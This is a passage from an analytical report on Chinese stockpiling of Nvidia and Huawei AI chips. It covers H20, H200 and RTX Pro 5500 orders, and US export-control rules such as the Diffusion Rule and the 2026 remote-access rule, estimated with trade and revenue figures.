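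The memory was also the more expensive part of the stockpile. If all 2.9 million dies came from the $500 million of wafers, they cost about $170 each, or $340 for the two in a 910C. The chip's eight stacks of memory would have cost at least $1,140.

Besides drawing on its die bank, Huawei was getting new Ascend dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Those chips would need roughly 10 million more HBM stacks. Huawei could therefore expect to run short of memory before it ran short of dies, unless CXMT or smugglers could supply the difference.

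In trade talks in 2025, the Chinese government asked US officials to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues. This suggests that the government also thought China had too little memory for its processor dies, though its negotiators may only have thought that the United States was more likely to compromise on memory.

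## The H20 before April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 after the October 2023 rule blocked its A800 and H800. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models*. Chinese companies then ordered even more in the first three months of 2025. Most of those chips did not arrive, because on 9 April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

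### Little computing power but fast memory

The H20 can perform 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, a paper from a Washington think tank that wanted to stop the chip's export. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP is about 15% of the H100's and just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the October 2023 rule. The rule set no limit on memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more than the H100. Somala's *Ban the H20* lists 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100.

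Memory matters most in inference, which means running a finished model. In training, a processor works on many words at once and does a lot of calculation on the data it fetches. In inference, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and stored data about the conversation so far. Somala estimates that processors use about 10% of their computing power while generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

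If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them from memory 57 times a second and an H100 49 times. These rates cap the number of tokens per second that each chip can produce for a single user. The H20's lead of about 18% in this example is close to the 20% that Somala and the Institute for Progress give for inference.

Nikkei Asia, however, puts the H20's inference capability at 20% of the H100's. The two claims probably describe different ways of using the chips. A server that answers many users together can read the weights once for all of them, so it spends more of its time on calculation, where the H100 is faster. The H20 was therefore better than the H100 for some inference work and much worse for the rest, and it was a poor chip for training.

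### DeepSeek and the threat of a restriction

Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's weakened chips, according to heise online's *Chinese companies order more H20 chips from Nvidia for DeepSeek*. Sales of 1 million H20s in 2024 suggest this reluctance was brief. Demand rose again after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was cheap to run and anyone could download it, so many companies wanted to offer it to their users.

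The H20 suited R1 unusually well. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model, while one with eight H100s has only 640. But DeepSeek had cut the stored conversation data by more than 90%, which reduced the H20's advantage in short conversations because the processor spent less time waiting for memory.

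Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to its messaging app WeChat in February. That month, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their H20 orders since DeepSeek's rise. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers with H20s and DeepSeek's models already installed. A source at a large server maker said that only rich financial and telecoms companies had bought AI servers before then.

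DeepSeek's success also made a US restriction more likely. Reuters reported in January that officials were considering curbs on the H20, and in February Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for them because of DeepSeek. Within a few weeks, Chinese companies had gained both a new use for the chip and a new reason to fear losing it, so the timing of their orders cannot show which mattered more.

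People in the industry gave different explanations for the orders. The sources who spoke to Reuters in February attributed them to DeepSeek, although Reuters thought the threat of controls could have played a part. After the restriction, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance". Nikkei's sources also said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for a ban in 2024, before DeepSeek became famous.

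Both groups may have slanted their answers. In February, a company that admitted to stockpiling would have strengthened the case for a ban. By the time of the Nikkei report, the ban was in place, and executives may have exaggerated how well they had prepared in order to reassure investors. The requested delivery dates are better evidence. The three companies asked Nvidia for roughly a year's supply as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May. Companies responding only to growth would have had less reason to want all the chips at once, since they would have needed time to build data centres for them.

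Smaller buyers were already having trouble finding H20s in March. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* describes a notice to clients, apparently from the server maker H3C, stating that the company's H20 inventory was nearly gone and that it expected new shipments by mid-April. H3C would prioritize long-term customers whose orders were more profitable. The company later denied issuing the notice, but a distributor confirmed the shortage and said sellers had promised chips, then sold them to others at higher prices.

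### How much the companies ordered

Three reports give different totals for the orders:

- On 2 April, The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.
- In mid-April, Reuters reported $18 billion of orders since the start of the year, in a story carried as The Financial Express' *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025).
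- Later that month, Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had requested around 1 million chips. A second source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

The three totals can all be right. Nikkei's $12 billion covers rush orders from three companies, while the other two figures appear to include more customers and orders with later delivery dates. Reuters's $18 billion also covers about two more weeks than The Information's $16 billion, which was a minimum. Nikkei's total is therefore probably part of The Information's, which is part of Reuters's.

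Nikkei's figures imply a price of about $12,000 per chip, the same as estimates for 2024. At that price, $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s and $18 billion would buy 1.5 million. The actual number of chips could be lower if the orders included complete servers or networking equipment.

Some later accounts described the orders as purchases or deliveries. TechNode, summarising Nikkei, wrote that the three companies had "secured" 1 million H20s, although Nikkei's source said that Nvidia had delivered fewer than they requested. Feng and Allyn (2025) wrote in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that Chinese companies had "purchased" $16 billion of H20s in three months. That would have been nearly as much as Nvidia's $17 billion revenue from China in the whole previous fiscal year.

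The orders may also overstate what the companies wanted, since buyers who expect a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need.

### Notice to Nvidia on 9 April

On 4 April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida estate. On 9 April, Feng and Allyn reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the White House had paused its plan to restrict the H20. Two sources told them that officials had worked on the controls for months and could have introduced them that week. One said the White House changed course after Nvidia promised to invest in US data centres.

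The government notified Nvidia of the licence requirement the same day. Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April, a day after learning that it would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department then confirmed that it was also restricting AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

NPR's sources may have been right that officials had shelved a new rule, but wrong that sales would continue. Feng and Allyn also reported that a staff shortage at BIS had delayed the controls and that its most senior export control expert had left. Officials could still have stopped the sales with a notice to one company, which takes much less work than a new rule. No public document explains how they made the decision.

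The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese companies would use the chips in a supercomputer. US rules already prohibited this, which may be why BIS did not need a new rule. They define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of three or four ordinary houses. The Institute for Progress had argued that the orders would break this rule. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach the limit:

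200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,700

To stay below the limit for each cluster, the buyers would have had to divide 1.3 million chips among nearly 500 clusters. This calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, Nvidia's reduced-precision format. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, each cluster could have about 4,500 chips, and the buyers would have needed around 290 clusters. Dividing the chips among that many clusters is still implausible for companies that prefer large data centres.

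The licence requirement also applied to sales outside China if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, according to Nvidia (2025). Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese companies were looking into buying Nvidia chips abroad, where it said US export controls did not apply. That claim was wrong for H20s sold to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign owners.

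For six days, Nvidia's customers seem not to have known about the notice. Major Chinese cloud companies still expected deliveries by the end of the year, and even Nvidia's sales staff in China did not appear to know, according to The Financial Express. heise online's *Nvidia's costs could double due to new US export rules* reports that Nvidia had earlier assured Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent that new controls would not affect their orders. A customer who had learned of the notice on 9 April could not have received more chips from Nvidia, but could have bought some from Chinese dealers before they raised their prices.

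Buyers had no formal notice period, but the first reports of a ban appeared in January, at least 68 days before the notice on 9 April. That was too late for most new orders, because Nvidia usually needed more than six months to deliver such chips, according to heise online. With a six-month wait, chips ordered in early October 2024 would have arrived just before 9 April. Companies that began preparing in 2024 therefore had a much better chance of receiving their chips than those that waited for reports of a ban, although Nvidia could fill some later orders from chips it had already made.

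### How many chips arrived

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the reported orders. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that all of the quarter's H20 revenue came before 9 April, and that the company had planned to sell about $8 billion of the chips in the next quarter. This table also includes the sales that the notice blocked, and converts the amounts into chips at $12,000 each:

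| H20 sales | $ billion | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, 27 January to 8 April 2025 | 4.6 | 380,000 |
| Blocked, 9 to 27 April | 2.5 | 210,000 |
| Planned, 28 April to 27 July | 8.0 | 670,000 |
| Total | 15.1 | 1,260,000 |

Kress said that Nvidia also had orders for later delivery, so total known demand was more than $15.1 billion. This makes the reports of $16 billion and $18 billion credible. The match is inexact because some of the $4.6 billion must have filled orders from 2024. The $8 billion is less certain than the other figures because Kress later in the call described it as "a possibility" for the quarter.

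The $4.6 billion worth of H20s that Nvidia delivered between late January and the cutoff could have filled at most 29% of the $16 billion in orders, or 26% of the $18 billion. The share of new orders filled was probably lower, because some of these deliveries would have gone toward older orders. The figures exclude deliveries in the first 26 days of January, which fell in the previous fiscal quarter. Nikkei Asia's source said that several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders had shipped, which is plausible only if older orders made up a small part of the $4.6 billion.

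If nearly all the H20s from 2024 went to China, the country had received roughly 1.4 million by 9 April. Most were probably in use. Neither Nvidia nor its customers have published how many were spare.

The notice of the export restriction came just before a large batch of planned deliveries. Nvidia had sold about $64 million of H20s a day up to 8 April, and its plan required sales of about $132 million a day for the remaining 19 days of the quarter. This fits the notice attributed to H3C, which forecast new shipments by mid-April. If the restriction had come two or three weeks later, Chinese companies could have received up to 210,000 more chips.

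Even without the restriction, Nvidia would probably have missed the end-of-May target. Assuming it spread the next quarter's sales evenly, its planned sales from late January to the end of May came to about $10 billion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had asked for more than $12 billion worth of chips.

The planned H20 sales to China, $15.1 billion in six months, were also high by past standards, at about 2.5 times the 2024 rate, or 1.9 times if the 2024 sales took place over only nine months. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue had risen by 73% in a year, so by either measure Chinese demand was growing faster than the rest of the market. In 2023, by contrast, Chinese purchases of the A800 and H800 had only kept pace with Nvidia's other sales. DeepSeek could explain the whole difference, but the request for a year's supply by May makes it likely that front-loading and stockpiling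 contributed.

### Nvidia's unsold chips

The restriction left Nvidia with H20s, parts and supplier commitments that it could not easily use. On 15 April it warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The final charge was lower, at $4.538 billion, which Kress attributed to Nvidia reusing certain materials. She said that the government had given no "grace period" to sell the inventory and that the H20 had no market outside China.

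The charge reflects what the goods cost Nvidia, so it is not comparable with the value of the blocked orders. If production costs were 40% to 50% of the H20's price, goods that cost $5.5 billion would have sold for about $11 billion to $14 billion. Nvidia has not published the H20's profit margin, but this range is close to the value of the orders it could not fill, which was $10.5 billion up to July plus an unknown amount after that. Nvidia had apparently already bought or committed to buying supplies for most of those orders.

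Nvidia therefore also had a stockpile, although it had not wanted one. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that it still had several hundred thousand H20s, including some H20Es, a version with more memory. These chips could reach China quickly if the government changed its mind.

### The July reversal

In July 2025, three months after the notice, the Trump administration assured Nvidia and AMD that it would allow exports of the H20 and MI308, and the companies said they would resume sales, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. Huang had recently met officials at the White House. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare earth minerals and magnets.

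The announcement did not restore the earlier trade. Nvidia still needed licences, which the US government began granting only in August, and Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* later described the approvals as limited. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was pressing the country's large technology companies not to buy the H20, which helped Huawei and other Chinese chip designers.

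Patel and colleagues did not believe that Chinese companies had lost interest in the H20. They expected the Chinese government to relent once Huawei ran out of HBM for its own accelerators, and suggested that the government might be feigning indifference to get a more powerful Nvidia chip. The first explanation fits the large orders earlier in the year, since the companies' need for computing power had not disappeared in four months. The second is speculation about the government's motives. In either case, low sales after July are poor evidence that the companies had bought enough H20s before the ban.

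The reversal could have made stockpiling look like a mistake. For example, a company might have bought 10,000 spare H20s for $120 million in March and left them in storage. If Nvidia had resumed normal sales in August, the company could have kept its money until then and bought the same chips, or possibly the H20E. The reserve would have been useful only if the company had needed it between April and August.

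Normal sales did not resume, so the chips that companies already had kept much of their scarcity value. Pressure from the Chinese government added to this by discouraging companies from replacing or expanding their stock, even when the United States allowed it. Companies that had received H20s before 9 April could keep using them, but those that had only placed orders now needed a US licence and also had to consider their own government's wishes.

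Stockpiled H20s could also lose value if the US government allowed sales of a better chip. In January 2026 it opened a route for sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That made the H20 much less attractive for training. But the H200's memory bandwidth is only about 20% higher, so a stockpiled H20 was still nearly as fast at generating text for a few users at a time.

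## H200 and RTX Pro 5500 orders in 2026

By 2026, the Chinese government was also limiting how many Nvidia chips its companies could import. In January the US government created a way for Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, but in November about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong. Chinese companies also ordered about 6 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia had not yet begun to deliver.

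### US licences and Chinese import limits

President Trump cleared H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, after trade talks with China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the arrangement put a 25% tariff on the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and which had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

By May, the US government had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. The licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, or about 1 million in total. By November, the government had approved roughly two dozen companies, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Some had permission only to handle the chips, for example by assembling servers, so the total licensed quantity may not have doubled.

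US officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle to H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" under the licences and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

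The Chinese government was holding up the remaining orders. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the government would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

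A company can import only as many chips as the stricter government allows. If it has a US licence for 100,000 H200s and Chinese permission for 10,000, it can import only 10,000, even if it fears that the US will withdraw the licence. Before earlier restrictions took effect, worried buyers could take delivery as early as possible. In 2026, a US licence was of little use for stockpiling in mainland China without a Chinese import permit. Companies short of computing power would probably have installed the few chips they received instead of storing them.

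Deliveries started in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and by November several large internet companies had received about that many. Nvidia had trouble predicting what China would let in. In late August it was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

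If each H200 sold for $30,000, the $2.4 billion in revenue would represent 80,000 chips, enough for eight companies to receive 10,000 each. The real number may be lower, since the revenue could include complete servers. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that 600,000 chips were waiting to go to mainland China, but they did not say who owned them. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

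The chips probably collected in Hong Kong because US export controls treat it as part of China, while China's customs border excludes it. Sending an H200 there requires a US licence, but the chip does not need Chinese import approval until it moves to the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese companies had not bought most of this stock. If the whole $2.4 billion had paid for these chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each:

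$2,400,000,000 ÷ 600,000 = $4,000

That is far below any plausible price for an H200. Earlier sales could not make up the difference, because Kessler had described shipments up to mid-July as trivial.

Nvidia is the most likely owner of the Hong Kong stock. In August it held about half a million H200s that it had intended mainly for China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarises a Financial Times report. That figure and the Hong Kong figure probably include many of the same chips, so adding them would count those chips twice. If Kessler was right, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock arrived after mid-July. Some of it may belong to companies such as Lenovo, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and Chinese customers may have paid deposits on other chips.

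On this evidence, the chips are mostly unsold inventory. Chinese companies wanted them but had not built up a reserve they could use whenever they liked. Nvidia was also left with unsold H20s in 2025.

Chinese regulators offered to let companies run H200s in Hong Kong instead of importing them. Few could, because the city lacks suitable data centres and enough spare electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

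Mainland prices also rose while the chips sat nearby. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. This is one source's account of asking prices in an unofficial market, so it does not show what most buyers paid. The United States had not yet allowed any H200 sales to China a year earlier, so if the price tripled after the US ban ended, the Chinese limits and growing demand were together enough to keep the chips scarce.

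### What a policy change would do to the stock

If the Chinese government opened the border, the chips could reach mainland data centres very quickly. They would add a great deal of computing power, since an H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, compared with 2,368 for an H20:

600,000 × 15,800 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 4.0 million

The Hong Kong stock has as much computing power as 4 million H20s, nearly three times the number China had received by April 2025. The H200's lead over the H20 is much smaller in memory speed than in computing power.

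A short notice period would also be more useful to buyers because the stock is in Hong Kong and trucks could deliver it within days, whereas A800s and H20s often took months to arrive. If BIS announced that H200 licences would end in 30 days, and the Chinese government responded by lifting its limits, companies could import far more in that month than they had in the whole year. BIS could prevent this by ending the licences immediately, as it did with the H20.

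If the licences ended immediately, the effect would depend on who owned the chips. Nvidia could try to sell its chips in other countries, which it could not do with the H20. A Chinese company that had already paid for chips in Hong Kong would be worse off, because US controls also cover later transfers and BIS could forbid it to move them to the mainland. Enforcing this would be hard once the company had the chips. A savings clause like the one in December 2024 would not cover goods in a warehouse.

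US policy could well tighten. The New York Times found that two companies approved to handle H200s had no visible presence at their listed addresses, and that others had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. BIS said it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Chinese buyers could reasonably treat reports like the Times's as an informal warning, because they put pressure on officials to restrict the licences.

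Nvidia stopped the sales before either government announced a change. On 17 November, Colette Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, no further change had been reported, and Nvidia had not said what would happen to the chips in Hong Kong.

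Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said on the same call that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News suggests that Nvidia would rather lose the revenue than risk angering the US government. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before, and Nvidia had just created a board committee on export controls. But China was already refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may instead have given up on a small and unpredictable market.

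### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

The RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for powerful desktop computers, is among the strongest products Nvidia can still sell in China under US rules. In September, China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to report how many they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) took this as a sign that the government might allow the purchases.

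On 20 October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards. At about $11,400 each, they would cost more than $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million in total, but one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Another said Nvidia had told its partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested.

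Bloomberg published further estimates on 4 November, which Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) summarises. The table compares them with the October figures:

| Quantity | Number of cards | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than 3 million | Orders |
| All Chinese customers | About 6 million | Orders |
| World output in 2027 | At most 3 million | Possible production |
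| 5% to 10% of Chinese orders | 300,000 to 600,000 | Expected deliveries |
| One large buyer's projection to the end of 2027 | 700,000 | Expected deliveries |
| Next four months, from November | About 60,000 | Expected deliveries |

None of these figures counts cards that had already reached China. Nvidia planned to send samples in December and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* is therefore misleading when it says the companies "spent" $35 billion. Its headline also overstates the shortage, because the 1% covers only the first four months.

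The estimates for 2027 are fairly close to one another, but they fit poorly with an output of 3 million. China would receive only 10% to 23% of that output despite having ordered twice as much. Nvidia may be reserving most of the cards for other countries, or it may make far fewer than 3 million. Two of Reuters' sources expected it to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next data-centre platform.

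### Why Chinese companies ordered so many

Buyers must have feared a ban after the restrictions on the A800, H800 and H20. One smaller buyer, the Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s. It warned investors that supply shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery, according to Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026).

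But a year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance and the same risk of being banned. They thought it was too expensive for what it could do, and they hoped the United States would allow better chips. Reuters' sources said this hope had since faded while computing power remained scarce. These changes explain the new orders better than the risk of a ban, which already existed in 2025.

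Ordering cards for 2027 is also poor protection against a ban, because the restrictions of 2023 and 2025 blocked orders that Nvidia had not yet delivered. A company that mainly feared a ban would try to buy cards it could receive immediately. The price of the RTX 6000D in China doubled after Nvidia discontinued it, so some companies apparently did this, but companies that needed more computing power would have done the same.

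The evidence of real demand is stronger. Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, which cites the Financial Times. Chinese production of AI chips doubled in 2026 but still did not meet the companies' demand. Renting chips abroad to make up the difference was also becoming harder, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

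All three of Reuters' sources said the companies would use the new cards mainly for inference. The Chinese government wanted them to use Chinese chips for this work, so the orders suggest that the companies did not expect to get enough of those chips.

The number of cards is harder to explain by real demand. Six million is up to six times as many as the companies had bought in a year. The total value of about $70 billion is less implausible, since it is roughly two-thirds of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in one quarter. Chinese companies that could hardly buy Nvidia's better chips might want to spend that much over a year or two, but they would have to increase their purchases of these cards extremely quickly.

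Rationing could account for much of the gap. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to get 10% of its order has to request 1 million. If every customer had expected 10%, orders for 6 million cards would represent a need for only 600,000. If they had expected half, the need would be 3 million. The reports do not mention deposits or cancellation fees, which would make over-ordering expensive.

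The ministry's request in September could have had a similar effect. Companies that expected the Chinese government to ration import permits, as it had with the H200, had good reason to report ambitious plans. The total may also include some cards twice, if both a cloud company and its server supplier ordered them.

The timing is weak evidence against this explanation. The reported total was more than 6 million on 20 October and still about 6 million on 4 November, although Nvidia had by then warned its partners about the shortage. If buyers had responded to the warning by inflating their requests, the total would have risen. But they may have expected rationing and inflated their requests from the start, and two rounded figures from anonymous sources could fail to show a large change.

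The companies probably needed the card, but they probably ordered so many because they expected rationing. Some may have ordered sooner because they feared a US ban, though the reported figures can be explained without that fear. Deliveries in 2027 should make the reasons clearer. If companies install the cards immediately and keep the rest of their orders, they needed most of what they requested. Cancellations as soon as supply improves would mean that much of the $70 billion in orders did not reflect real demand.

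## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the remote-access rule of 2026

Chinese companies that cannot import enough AI chips can rent them in other countries, and the US government has issued two rules that covered those countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave sellers four months to comply, but the government abandoned it before the deadline. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it.

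### Four months' notice of the Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. It would have exempted close US allies from most of its requirements and limited the total computing power that companies could send to most other countries. A data-centre company in Malaysia therefore had a reason to buy early, because other importers could have used up the country's limit first.

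BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. Companies had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it, and a year to comply with a few paragraphs. Goods already in transit on 15 May had until 16 June to arrive, according to PRIA's online summary, *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*.

The notice period was 122 days from the announcement, the same as Huawei's in 2020. Unlike Huawei's, it allowed new orders. But if other Nvidia chips took as long to deliver as the H20, an order placed on 13 January would have arrived after mid-July, too late even for the savings clause. Most buyers could only speed up existing orders or look for servers that dealers had in stock.

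Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, so they could not simply order more before May 2025. Buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand did not need licences, so a rush to buy is more likely to have happened there.

Buyers also had reason to doubt that the rule would survive. Donald Trump took office a week after the announcement, and the chip industry and US partners objected to it. In May, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during that time whether parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

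### Server imports and the missing months

The Diffusion Rule should be a good test of front-loading, because no restriction followed the 15 May deadline and importers could keep buying. If they had brought purchases forward, imports would have risen before the deadline and then fallen, whereas ordinary growth would have continued.

It is unknown how far the Diffusion Rule raised imports into the Gulf and Southeast Asia between January and May 2025. *No Red Flags*, a December 2026 SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), includes trade statistics, but it mainly tracks servers that passed through Southeast Asia on their way to China, and the largest change came in 2026. Even a large increase in early 2025 would not be enough to prove a rush. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue grew by 73% in the year to April 2025, so imports into Malaysia could have grown as fast without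 any new rule.

Some servers that went to Southeast Asia may also have been meant for China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that US prosecutors allege a company based in the region bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went to China. The defendants have not been convicted. If the allegation is true, those purchases were driven more by the existing ban on sales to China than by the Diffusion Rule.

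The 2026 statistics are better evidence of this indirect trade. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. If Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia and a trader then sends it on to China, China's figures therefore list it as Taiwanese.

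Not all of these are AI servers, because the customs category also includes ordinary ones, which companies can legally sell to China. But the average unit in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade was worth $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. The average rose steeply in 2026 and exceeded the average for servers going to the United States.

That is good evidence that the trade included many AI servers, but it does not show how many. The average could also have risen because newer AI servers cost more, or because traders shipped fewer cheap ones. Nanos and colleagues call the public data "infallible", which is too strong because the statistics do not separate the products in question.

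SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It compares the chips leaving factories with the data centres it can find elsewhere, so it may count some chips as being in China when they are in storage or in a data centre it missed outside China. The estimate does not separate chips in use from spare inventory.

### What the remote-access rule restricts

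Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally import. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule mostly works around that position. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than its usual presumption of denial for China.

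"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A data centre could therefore provide Chinese companies with about 760 H200s without needing a licence under this part of the rule. That is enough for a small AI lab to run its models, but ByteDance alone had received about 10,000 H200s in China by August.

The threshold also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one facility. If a Chinese company rents 500 H200s at each of two sites, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the provider needs a licence.

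The rule covers changes of use after the original export, so providers cannot avoid it by importing chips for other customers and later renting them to Chinese ones. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses rely on such systems.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies even if the data centre receiving the chips has no Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials, so buyers elsewhere in the region also have reason to worry.

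### Three days, 30 days and 90 days

BIS gave far less notice than it had for the Diffusion Rule:

| | Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement or filing | 13 January 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| General deadline for sellers | 15 May 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Formal notice period | 122 days | 3 days |
| Last day for goods already en route | 16 June 2025 | 21 December 2026 |
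| Longer deadline | 15 January 2026, for a few paragraphs | 17 February 2027, for existing data centres |

The notice period for the remote-access rule may have been a day longer, because BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday, 15 November, and links to the text. Either way, a company could not have ordered, received and installed a server in that time.

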